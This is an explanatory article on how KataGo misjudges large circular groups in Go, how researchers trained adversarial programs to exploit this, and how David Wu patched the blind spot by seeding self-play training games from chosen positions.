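# How KataGo's known blind spots are patched by starting self-play games from chosen positions

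## KataGo, self-play and the misreading of circular groups

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. David Wu, known online as lightvector, published it in 2019, and since November 2020 volunteers have lent their computers to kata1, the public training run that produces its newer versions. KataGo learned Go through self-play, in which it played against itself and trained on the results. This left it with blind spots, kinds of position that it misjudges so badly that even searching many moves ahead does not reliably correct the error. Wu patches them by starting a small share of the training games from such positions instead of from an empty board. The best-known blind spot concerns large groups of stones that close into a ring. In 2022 researchers trained a program that exploits this blind spot to beat KataGo, although the program loses to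 human beginners.

### Liberties, capture and two eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every crossing it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

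An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if the move takes the group's last liberty, so a group with one eye can still die, because the attacker can fill the outside liberties first and the eye last. A group with two eyes is safe because no single move fills both. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead once it can no longer escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups without two eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other first. Judging a group therefore mostly means counting its eyes and liberties.

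### How KataGo learns

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and gives two main outputs: the policy, a probability for each possible next move, and the value, an estimate of who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. As Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, at each position on its way down the tree it follows the move with the highest

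V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value found so far in positions after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Visits measure how much search a move has received.

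Because the search looks ahead, its distribution of visits across moves is usually a better guide than the policy it started from. Training therefore moves the policy towards that distribution, and the value towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the next batch of games, and the loop repeats. The main training run in Wu's paper began with random play and, after 4.2 million games in 19 days, ended stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

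Training reduces the network's error on positions drawn from recent self-play games, so a kind of position that never arises in them has no influence on the network, and a very rare kind has almost none. Self-play also has no separate opponent who might expose a mistake. Suppose the network rates a doomed black group as safe. The same network guides both players' moves, so White is unlikely to try to capture the group, Black wins, and the result reinforces the wrong value.

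Search offers limited help. KataGo adds random noise to the policy at the root of each training search so that unexpected moves have a chance of being tried, but deeper in the tree a move with a tiny P goes untried for a long time. With the constants in Wu's paper, an untried move starts with a value up to 0.2 below the average for its position. If P is 0.001, the exploration term makes up that 0.2 only after more than 30,000 playouts through the position. Even then, the same mistaken network evaluates every line that stops short of the capture.

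### An adversary trained to find the gap

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The victim was the strongest KataGo network of June 2022, which they kept frozen. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against the victim. It could query the victim's network on any position but had no access to the weights. When the adversary's search reached the victim's turn, it chose the reply using the victim's policy, whereas ordinary self-play would have used the adversary's. A random network loses every game to KataGo, so training started against an early, weaker version playing without search. It then moved on to stronger versions and finally to the June 2022 network with up to 131,072 visits a move.

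The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network, playing without search, treated those stones as dead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would agree to remove the dead stones before counting, but the computer rules used in these games, which KataGo had also trained on, leave them in place, and territory with enemy stones in it scores nothing. The network lost 247 of 250 games by passing, each time with its estimated chance of winning above 99.5%. Wang and colleagues fixed this themselves with a hard-coded rule that KataGo may not pass while it has a legal move outside territory that is provably its own. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

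They repeated the training against the version with this rule, and the new adversary found the attack on circular groups. In one typical game, annotated by an expert on the team, it opened so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo gradually surrounded this group with a connected ring of stones. From move 74 the adversary surrounded the ring, taking more than a hundred moves. Up to move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a human with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In such games the network's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture.

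The results against the June 2022 network, without the passing rule, were as follows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could lie anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties in percentage terms. More search clearly helps KataGo, but not enough to rely on. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, and it chose a losing move every time.

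The games tend to end with large margins because a single capture decides the result. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, shows ten games at 4,096 visits against the version with the passing rule. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

The adversary is still a weak Go player. One of the authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre graphics chip), which the authors estimate is 14% of the computation used to train the victim.

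Humans can also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server, without computer help. He also beat Leela Zero, another self-taught program. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. Those rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should never win such a game, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

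### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu had noticed the weakness before anyone exploited it. He recalled, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that both misjudged circular groups. The attack added a way to produce such groups on demand.

Wu gave his fullest explanation in a 2023 comment on the discussion site LessWrong. It starts from the fact that KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that in each layer, every point on the board combines data from itself and its immediate neighbours, a 3-by-3 patch. Information from further away has to travel point by point through many layers. The input marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, but the network must compute any larger number. He suggests that it learns to count them by passing running totals along the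 stones of a group, with each point adding its own liberties to the total it receives before sending it on.

This method counts liberties correctly on a group with ends. Take four stones in a row with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties of their own, none of them shared. From left to right, the first stone passes on 1, the second passes on 1, and the third passes on 3. From right to left, the fourth passes on 1, the third passes on 3, and the second passes on 3. Each stone then adds the total from its left, the total from its right and its own liberties. The second stone gets 1 + 3 + 0 and the third gets 1 + 1 + 2. All four stones get the correct total, 4. The method also works on a group that branches like a tree, because every branch ends.

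If 24 stones instead form the outline of a square seven points wide, again with 4 liberties in all, the totals never reach an end. After 24 steps, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals have each counted every stone once and stand at 4. A stone with no liberties of its own adds them up to 8. Its count rises to 16 after 48 steps and 24 after 72. If the enemy group around the ring has 7 liberties, the ring is losing the race by 4 to 7, yet on the inflated count it leads by 24 to 7. The June 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers with two such convolutions in each, enough for three laps. These figures only illustrate the idea; nobody has found this procedure in KataGo's weights.

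A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and self-play rarely requires it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and examples are common. Many large rings are alive anyway, as lightvector pointed out, so the wrong method often gives the right answer. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games.

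The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but left the inside group surrounded, the misjudgement went away, whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. Wang and colleagues found the same with smaller changes. In one position from a real game, they swapped the colour of a single stone, which opened the ring without changing the liberty counts, the fate of any group or the best move. Many KataGo versions evaluated the two boards very differently.

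These tests show that the closed loop triggers the error, but not that the network is counting repeatedly. Wu was over 70% confident in his explanation, and surer of the general picture, that a convolutional network had too few examples to learn from, than of the details. He said he had no idea whether a different architecture would do better.

### A network without convolutions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and connects every patch directly to every other in a single layer, so information no longer has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. They trained this network from scratch on its own self-play games, and by their estimate it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and passed it at 65,536. According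 to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third after misplaying a corner opening that KataGo had also misplayed until Wu added positions from it to the training.

The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned it against the transformer, and the fine-tuned adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The attack follows the familiar course. *Vision transformer* describes a game in which the adversary had its inside group in place by move 49 and the transformer closed the ring around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inside group at move 255, but the adversary re-entered the space and built another, and by move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring.

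The error also occurs on small boards. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position that is a win for Black, but the transformer, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%. In this case more search corrected the error, lowering the estimate for the unbroken ring to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, but their experiment shows only that a network can have it without convolutions. KataGo may still miscount in the way Wu describes, while the transformer makes the same error for a different reason. The result doesn't count against the other half of Wu's account, the shortage of examples, because the transformer also learned from self-play without specially chosen positions. Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely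 remaining cause. They allow that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might resist the attack, but they doubt that a few more layers would help, because the attack already works on 13-by-13 boards.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks has produced better results, though on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this network, ResTNet, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong human amateurs. Each network then played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 openings in which the circular pattern was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games and ResTNet lost 23.91%, although ResTNet still lost up to half its games from some openings. ResTNet was also better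 at predicting who would own each point at the end.

The gap between the two networks is large enough to suggest that architecture matters to some degree. ResTNet's robustness in ordinary play is harder to judge. Starting with the ring already formed makes the defender's task harder than it would be from an empty board. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet, and adapting was what made the attack on the pure transformer so effective.

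## How chosen positions are put into KataGo's training games

Wu's remedy keeps the existing network, rather than training a new architecture from scratch, and changes where a few of its training games start. In June 2021, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, he asked players to send him corner openings that KataGo misjudged. He explained that about once a month he fed game records into the training, and KataGo would then start games from positions in those records and play them to the end.

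### From a reported error to training data

Players find many of the errors. In the forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), the user dhu163 described one of KataGo's self-play training games, in which Black could have killed a large white group with a move at D11 but missed it and resigned. KataGo's analysis of the position put White 30 to 50 points ahead, and the estimate swung to Black only after dhu163 had played the line out to the end of the game. Wu replied that humans, unlike neural networks, adjust their judgement during a game as they read ahead. He wrote that more training should eventually fix the error, and would do so faster if he made positions from this game 0.0001% of the training, or one game in a million.

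To use such a position, Wu needs it as an SGF file, the standard text format for Go games. A file can hold alternative continuations as branches, alongside the moves played. KataGo has tools that turn these files into starting positions. *New Neural Net Architecture!*, a page of KataGo release notes, mentions one of them, dataminesgfs, among the commands for specialised training. It also lists a fix for how KataGo handles files that place the stones directly, without the moves that led to them. Someone who invents a position would record it this way.

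A training game then begins with the chosen position already on the board. The network plays both sides, using search, until the game ends, and then trains on the game like any other. The starting position comes without a label for who should win or which move is best. If the file contains a good move that KataGo had overlooked, KataGo learns to play it only if the move turns out well in the self-play games.

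According to KataGo's documentation of its training methods, positions within each game get more weight the further the search's visits departed from the network's policy, a difference called policy surprise. KataGo mixes full searches with faster, shallower ones, and normally only the fully searched positions enter the training data. KataGo divides half of their total weight evenly among them and the other half in proportion to policy surprise. Suppose a game has 100 such positions and a total weight of 100. Each position gets 0.5 from the even split. A position with a tenth of the game's total surprise gets another 5, for a total of 5.5, so KataGo writes it into the data either five or six times, with equal probability. When a search finds a move that the policy had rated as unlikely, the position therefore appears in the training data several times.

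The search still has to find the move, however. If Black overlooks D11 again in the seeded game, the white group survives and the result confirms the old estimate. Starting the game after the missed move can avoid this. KataGo may also reject a good move because it misreads something several moves later, so it helps to know where the error occurs. In the 2021 thread, lightvector posted an illustrated guide to following a line down to that point.

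### Hint moves

Wu can also attach a hint move to the position. The hint marks a move that may be unexpectedly good and guarantees that the move receives some of the random noise in the policy and a deeper search, according to a mid-2020 note in KataGo's *Bigger board sizes* release notes.

Without a hint, whether the correct move receives noise depends on luck. At the root of a training search, KataGo replaces 25% of the policy with noise, which is roughly like picking ten legal moves at random and giving each about 2.5%. Half of the noise favours moves that the policy already rates above most others, because even a badly underrated move usually ranks above the pointless ones, but the correct move can still go unpicked. KataGo's documentation shows three blind spots of an older network in which the correct move had a policy of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. Raising the last of these to 2.5% would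 make the exploration term in the search formula about 300 times larger. The release notes give no figure for how much noise a hint adds, so this only indicates the scale.

Starting with version 1.8.0, KataGo also runs more full searches and fewer fast ones in the few moves after a hint, according to its release notes. An unexpected move often works only with the right follow-up, which a fast search may also miss. The extra full searches also add more of these follow-up moves to the training data.

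KataGo doesn't have to play a hinted move. If deeper search finds that the move is bad, the visits go to other moves and the policy learns to keep avoiding the hinted one. The human only suggests where to look. With a plain seeded position, the human chooses only the stones on the board.

### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

An early trial of the method, in 2019, focused on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese problem collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other, one liberty can decide the outcome, and some early choices have effects a hundred moves later. Earlier programs, including KataGo's June 2019 version, missed many of the key moves. Wu trained that version for another week on 28 GPUs, as he described on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

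About 70% of the games started from the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which he kept so that the network would stay good at normal Go. He had first split the games evenly, but games that start on a partly filled board are shorter and yield fewer training positions, so less than half of the data came from games that started from the problem.

One in six of the seeded games began at the problem's initial position. The others began at random points along lines that human analysts had proposed or that KataGo had favoured in the first few days. Because the lines keep branching, late positions far outnumber early ones, and a uniform draw would have selected almost only late positions. Wu therefore made a position's chance of selection fall exponentially with its move number. For example, if every position led to two others, halving the chance at each move would make all move numbers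 equally likely.

He also adjusted White's extra points, called komi, to whatever KataGo currently estimated to be fair, with a little random variation. A single wasted point could then lose the game. With a fixed komi, one side might have been ahead by several points, and wasting one would not have changed the result. He did not give KataGo any best moves or evaluations from the human solutions.

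The network found the strangest move of the main human solution only in the last few days of the week. By the end, it responded to differences of a single liberty in the big fights and confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had discovered. It also found three new variations. The best human line had given Black a win by 3 points, but with KataGo's moves White seemed to win by 1 or 2. Early human analysis supported the new moves but was not conclusive. In a few lines the network's estimates were still far off, and in some it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what looked like the right move.

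Wu called the experiment informal. He made only one run, so it is hard to tell which of these choices mattered. Still, a program that had failed at the problem became a useful guide to it after a week of playing from it, without human labels. A volunteer called Friday9i continued the work, training a larger network on the problem for close to a year. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of specially trained networks, credits this line of work, together with long human analysis, with major advances in understanding the problem.

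This kind of training uses a lot of compute to repair one position. Wu ended by asking whether a program could be made good at constructed problems with less compute, and whether there was a more general remedy for its trouble with large fights and unusual shapes.

### Openings, ladders and rings

By mid-2020 Wu was using a smaller share of chosen positions to correct errors that come up in real games. KataGo's release notes describe a set of experimental networks that trained with 5% to 10% outside data, some of it from human games, as starting positions or hints. One target was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a very complicated joseki, or standard corner sequence, named after a Chinese professional. Until then, KataGo's main networks had used no outside data. A training game for the experimental networks might start from a position in a human game, but KataGo still played every move that followed.

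Old networks remained weak in the flying dagger joseki. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go forum, Wu explained that networks with fewer than 20 blocks all predate the blind-spot training. Only the larger ones had learned to correct their errors in the flying dagger and in some sharp lines of other corner openings.

Another group of positions came from ladders. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it with a single liberty after every move. The group dies at the edge unless it first reaches a friendly stone that helps it escape. In December 2021, sunshower posted a game record in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* in which KataGo had relied on a ladder that did not work. The strongest 40-block network of the time still suggested the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts, although the final network of KataGo's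 previous training run read the ladder correctly. Sunshower had found the position around June and waited to see whether ordinary training would correct the mistake, but it had not. Wu thought KataGo was misreading a deep tactic, which was not exactly a blind spot, and said he would see whether the position could be a useful training sample.

A member of the Online Go forum reported that Wu had also added broken ladders from professional games, and that KataGo now read them noticeably better without playing normal ladders any worse. Wu was more cautious in the thread, writing that blind-spot training had helped a bit but that even the large networks might still have some trouble. Positions often came from professional games because these sometimes contain a move better than any KataGo suggests.

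Circular groups hardly ever arise in such games, so they needed a different source. In December 2022 Wu began seeding kata1 with positions that, according to Tseng and colleagues, were written by hand and based on the original adversary's strategy. He added more as players online found other configurations. The first batch covered only the cyclic attack, not the passing attack. Tseng and colleagues and the forum thread describe the cyclic positions only as starting points for games, so it is unclear whether any of them carried hint moves.

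Wu was not satisfied with adding positions by hand. He discussed the problem in two GitHub threads, started on 27 November and 16 December 2022. The first grew out of the paper by Wang and colleagues and players' attempts to copy the attack. Readers of the threads reported on the Online Go forum that he was looking for a better solution. One forum member proposed building the adversary into the training. Each time KataGo learned to resist one attack, the system would automatically produce another adversary and more positions. Someone else liked the idea but expected it to need a lot of computation.

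### The share of seeded games

At first, about 0.08% of kata1's games started from cyclic positions, which have a circular group on the board. Volunteers uploaded 132,971 games in one week of mid-2026. If the share had not changed, about 106 of those games would have started from cyclic positions.

The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, though accounts differ on when. Tseng and colleagues link the increase to configurations players found after the first batch, and cite a message Wu wrote in 2023. But Wu had already given the higher figure in his LessWrong comment under *Go has been un-solved*, posted about two months after the seeding began. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, gives about 0.1% in its discussion of a network from May 2023. This may be the original figure, rounded.

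If Wu is right that large rings at risk of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, the first batch alone, at 0.08% of games, raised the number of games containing one by at least 80%. The increase in training data is probably somewhat smaller, because seeded games are shorter, as Wu noticed in 2019.

A larger share of ring positions would teach the network about rings faster but leave less training for everything else. According to KataGo's notes, the experimental networks of 2020 might be slightly weaker than their predecessors in some cases, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that rarely came up in self-play. A network from 2023 was much more specialized. It trained for a few months exclusively on 9-by-9 boards, including large trees of positions that the main networks misjudged. It is probably among the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but according to KataGo's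 list of extra networks, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

Tseng and colleagues put robustness first when they trained a defended network of their own. They were more willing than Wu to give up average strength, so 18% of the network's training games were against an adversary. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained the network to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the network. The June 2022 network they had started from then won 66% of its games against the defended one, with both using 4,096 visits a move. This result doesn't show how much strength is lost through seeding, because playing against an adversary differs from starting from a chosen position. It does suggest that special training has to be limited in a program meant mainly to be strong.

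Wu has continued the seeding, and not only for rings. In February 2024 he added positions from newly trained adversaries. According to KataGo's list of extra networks, a privately fine-tuned network posted in April 2025 was about as strong as the official ones in normal games, but it may fall behind on fixes for blind spots and other misjudged positions because the official training on them was continuing through 2025.

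## What the networks learned and how they fared against the original attack

When Wu added ring positions to the training in December 2022, he did not know whether such a small share would have any effect. Posting as lightvector, he called it a "very early experiment". According to his announcement, quoted by Wang and colleagues, the first batch included positions with hint moves as well as plain ones. He had also spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties or of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if some of the stones around it connect to the rest of the group only through it, because the opponent can threaten those stones and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, the stones also connect the other way round, so two such eyes can keep the group alive. With these contrasts, a network could not get all the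 positions right by treating every ring as dead.

### Test positions, network by network

The earliest signs of learning came from running successive networks on the same position. In one example from *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the policy probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three consecutive networks. Each network trains on a sliding window of recent games, which at that stage still included games from before the patch, so the poster expected larger gains once those games dropped out.

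For an untried move, the exploration term in the search formula grows with P × √N. This roughly fourfold rise in P therefore means the search first tries the move after about one-fifteenth as many visits.

Wu later compared two 60-block networks released about two days apart. The older one needed roughly 5,000 visits to find the key move, while the newer one needed roughly 500. The counts would be different in a match, because he had left on an analysis option that spreads visits over more moves and that KataGo does not use in real games.

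Wu said the two networks were about 21 and 22 releases into the training on rings and had both already learned a lot about them, correcting a forum member who had presented this as a comparison from before and after the patch. He said the newer network was just starting to learn about rings with larger eyes attached. The tenfold drop in visits is therefore one late step in the learning, and by the formula it requires only a threefold rise in policy. Both examples are single positions, and Wu noted that progress varied a good deal with the shape of the ring and its surroundings.

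### Why the last moves come first

Wu explained that this move had taken more than twenty networks to appear because the network has to evaluate the ring as killable at every step that follows. After playing the move, White still has to fill the ring's liberties. When Black captures three white stones, White must play back into the middle of the space they leave, and then go on filling liberties inside the eye. If the network evaluates the ring as alive at any of these steps, the search may find that the first move achieves nothing.

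The network therefore learns the sequence backwards from the capture. Once it evaluates the final positions correctly, a search that starts one move earlier can find that the move works. Training then raises the move's policy probability and corrects the value of the position before it, which makes the preceding move learnable. The networks learned the simplest facts about rings first, and Wu said that anyone could trace the learning by running example positions through the 21 or 22 networks in order.

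The same process explains why huge searches failed before the patch. Wu thought that ten million visits would be more than enough for either of his two networks, because each needed only a few visits to the key move to rate it as good. An earlier network might need many more. By the search formula, a move first tried after 5,000 total visits that keeps looking equally bad gets its tenth visit after about 500,000 and its 45th after about ten million. If the network also underrates the follow-up, 45 visits may not be enough to find it. Several such moves in a row could prevent the search from finding the capture.

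About two months into the patch, Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in policy and value on many ring positions. The predictions were still improving with each network, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others.

### Changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the board. They compared nine 40-block networks spaced roughly evenly through training. The June 2022 network was the middle one, and only the last two had trained on ring positions. On a ring from a real game, the activations of these two differed from the June 2022 network's much more than those of the other six did. The differences were small in the early layers and became pronounced from about layer 21.

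Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. The newest network differed from the June 2022 network across the whole board in two or three of these channels. The same channels changed in the June 2022 network when the researchers opened the ring by recolouring one stone. The change was fainter when the ring was alive anyway, and absent when the ring was already broken and the edit made no difference to it.

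So training on rings altered the same channels as opening the ring did. This suggests that the patch changed how the network processes loops, and didn't just teach it new answers for particular boards. But the test used only a handful of positions, and Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may only pass on an error from earlier layers.

### Replays against the 2022 adversary

The clearest measurements come from matches against the original adversary, with no further training. It used 600 visits a move throughout.

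| KataGo network | Trained on rings? | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 blocks, June 2022 | No | 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 |
| 60 blocks, December 2022 | No | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 blocks, May 2023 | Yes, for five months | No search | 2,000 | 118 |
| 60 blocks, May 2023 | Yes, for five months | 32 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 blocks, May 2023 | Yes, for five months | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |

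*Early adversarial training* reports the third result as KataGo's wins, 1,882 out of 2,000 games, or 94.1%. Tseng and colleagues write that the patched network never loses to the original adversary, but that passage doesn't give the number of visits. Their claim is compatible with the 94.1% figure if "never" refers to play with search. The 400 games at 1,600 visits put the adversary's true win rate below about 1%. The 50 games at 32 visits are weaker evidence, because an adversary that wins 5.9% of its games, as this one did against the network without search, would still lose 50 in a row about one time in twenty.

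The December 2022 network, the last one before the patch, lost all 50 games. It differed in size from the network the adversary was trained to beat and had six more months of training. If ordinary progress were enough to throw off such a specialised opponent, this network should have done better, so that progress probably doesn't explain the change.

After the patch, the adversary's win rate fell steadily over about six months. Wang and colleagues plotted it for networks with 40, 60 and 18 blocks, though the first 18-block network came out months after the patch, so it has no earlier results. All the networks learn from the same pool of self-play games, and they improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data. By May 2023 the 60-block network had completed 973 million training steps, about an eighth of its total, with ring positions in the data. The defence therefore took a lot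 of training to develop, even though it required few seeded games at any one time.

*Early adversarial training* displays a selection of games against the May 2023 network without search, chosen to include wins by the adversary. KataGo's four wins are by 224.5 to 367.5 points, which shows how one-sided the match had become. The largest margin is only possible if White owns every point on the board. The adversary's four wins are by 69.5 to 135.5 points, so KataGo still lost heavily when its defence failed.

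### Corner openings and ladders

Wu's earlier patches have no comparable measurements. For the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence he began to target in 2020, the evidence is mostly the judgement of people who studied the lines. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, write that KataGo solved its problem with such openings by training on a large collection of variations, while other programs still play some of them poorly. In the release notes for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the first patched networks were described more cautiously, as hopefully understanding the opening significantly better but perhaps still imperfectly because it is so complex.

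The forum post *Flying dagger tesujis* analyzes some of the surprising tactics using a network trained specifically on the opening. It describes some of the lines as outright blind spots for programs without that training, but does not guarantee that the analysis is correct.

The old networks never received any of these patches, but they are only a rough comparison because they are also smaller and less trained, which accounts for some of their mistakes in these openings. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu still expected them to be good enough for most amateurs in other positions.

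KataGo's skill at ladders is harder to credit to seeding, because a separate, hand-written routine reads basic ladders and passes the result to the network, so even the unpatched networks get these right. The seeded positions covered the remaining cases, such as moves that make or break a ladder from a distance, and the rare times when a player should play out a ladder that doesn't work. Wu saw only a small improvement in these cases.

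### The cost to ordinary strength

Nobody appears to have measured whether training on the ring positions made KataGo weaker in normal games than it would otherwise have been. That would require two networks trained identically except for the seeded positions, and kata1 is a single run. Its networks have become stronger since the patch, but they might have improved slightly faster without it.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the 2020 experiments, when 5% to 10% of the training used outside positions. KataGo's training history lists Elo ratings based on tens of thousands of games between KataGo networks at 1,200 visits. A 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss. In the four weeks after the experiments began, the 20-block network gained 10 points, the 30-block network 5 and the 40-block network 3. In the three to four weeks before, they had gained 16, 24 and 74 points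 respectively.

So strength held steady, but progress nearly stopped. The outside positions may not have caused the slowdown. When Wu lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, the 40-block network gained more than 200 points in under two weeks, even though some experiments with outside data were still running. According to the history, the experiments had mixed results and the late gains came from the lower learning rate.

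The first ring positions made up 0.08% of games, less than a sixtieth of the share from outside positions in 2020. If that larger share did no clear damage, the ring positions probably did little damage either. But the ratings come only from games among KataGo networks, so they may not reflect weaknesses or improvements that show up against other opponents.

### What a fixed opponent cannot test

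A win against the original adversary does not prove that KataGo can evaluate a ring correctly. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary had lost to an unpatched network, which may have won all ten without detecting the danger. Each game contained a ring or a group one stone short of one. In four, the adversary could have captured the group at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning.

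As the adversary trained against stronger networks, its win rate against an early, weaker KataGo network fell. After studying the games, Wang and colleagues suspected that the weaker network did not recognise the trap. It played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of these happened to save the group. A patched network could likewise learn a habit that defeats the adversary's usual plan without learning to count liberties round a loop.

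A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested a better test of whether a network has learned the concept. It should become less likely both to mistake doomed rings for safe ones and to mistake safe rings for doomed ones. The replays mostly test for the first error, since the adversary wins by capturing a ring that KataGo evaluates as safe. A network that overestimated the danger to rings might do just as well against the adversary. Wu's contrasting examples were meant to prevent this, but the match results don't show whether they worked.

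The frozen adversary also tests the networks only on the kinds of ring it has learned to build, and Wu drew many of the seeded positions from the adversary's own games. A high win rate against it therefore partly measures how well the networks handle positions like those they trained on.

The same thing happened with later attacks. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two newer adversaries that Tseng and colleagues had trained. One attacked rings and had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. The other used a different trick and had won 91% at 512 visits. Against the May 2024 network, at the same visits, they won 3% and 0%. The ring attacker's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding it.

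Wu does not think the wider problem is solved either. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But rings can differ in size, eyes, shared and outside liberties, and the number of groups fighting at once, and these features combine in far too many ways to cover by hand. A person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, but Wu thinks the network learns more by brute force, so it will still misjudge some combinations it has not seen enough of.

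## New adversaries trained against the patched networks

When the attack on rings was new, a contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* asked whether training could ever remove such errors. Image classifiers were a discouraging precedent. Carefully chosen noise can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and training on such pictures protects it against those exact noise patterns but leaves it just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. The contributor was more hopeful about Go because every attack so far had exploited something a person could name, such as early passing or rings. KataGo might learn these one at a time until no obvious weaknesses were left. The network would not have to judge every ring correctly, because search could correct the remaining errors if the network had roughly the right idea.

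The original adversary's defeats don't show whether a variant of its attack would still work, because a frozen adversary cannot look for one. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, therefore trained new adversaries against frozen copies of the patched networks, usually by fine-tuning an older adversary. As in the original attack, they gradually raised KataGo's visits during training. Against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks they went no higher than 1,024 visits, because games with more search take a lot of compute to generate. The win rates at 4,096 visits and above therefore show how well an attack works against deeper search than the adversary trained against.

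| KataGo network | Attack | New training (GPU-days) | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 1,155 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

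The GPU-days leave out the older adversaries from which each run started. All the adversaries used 600 visits a move.

### Rings in new places and shapes

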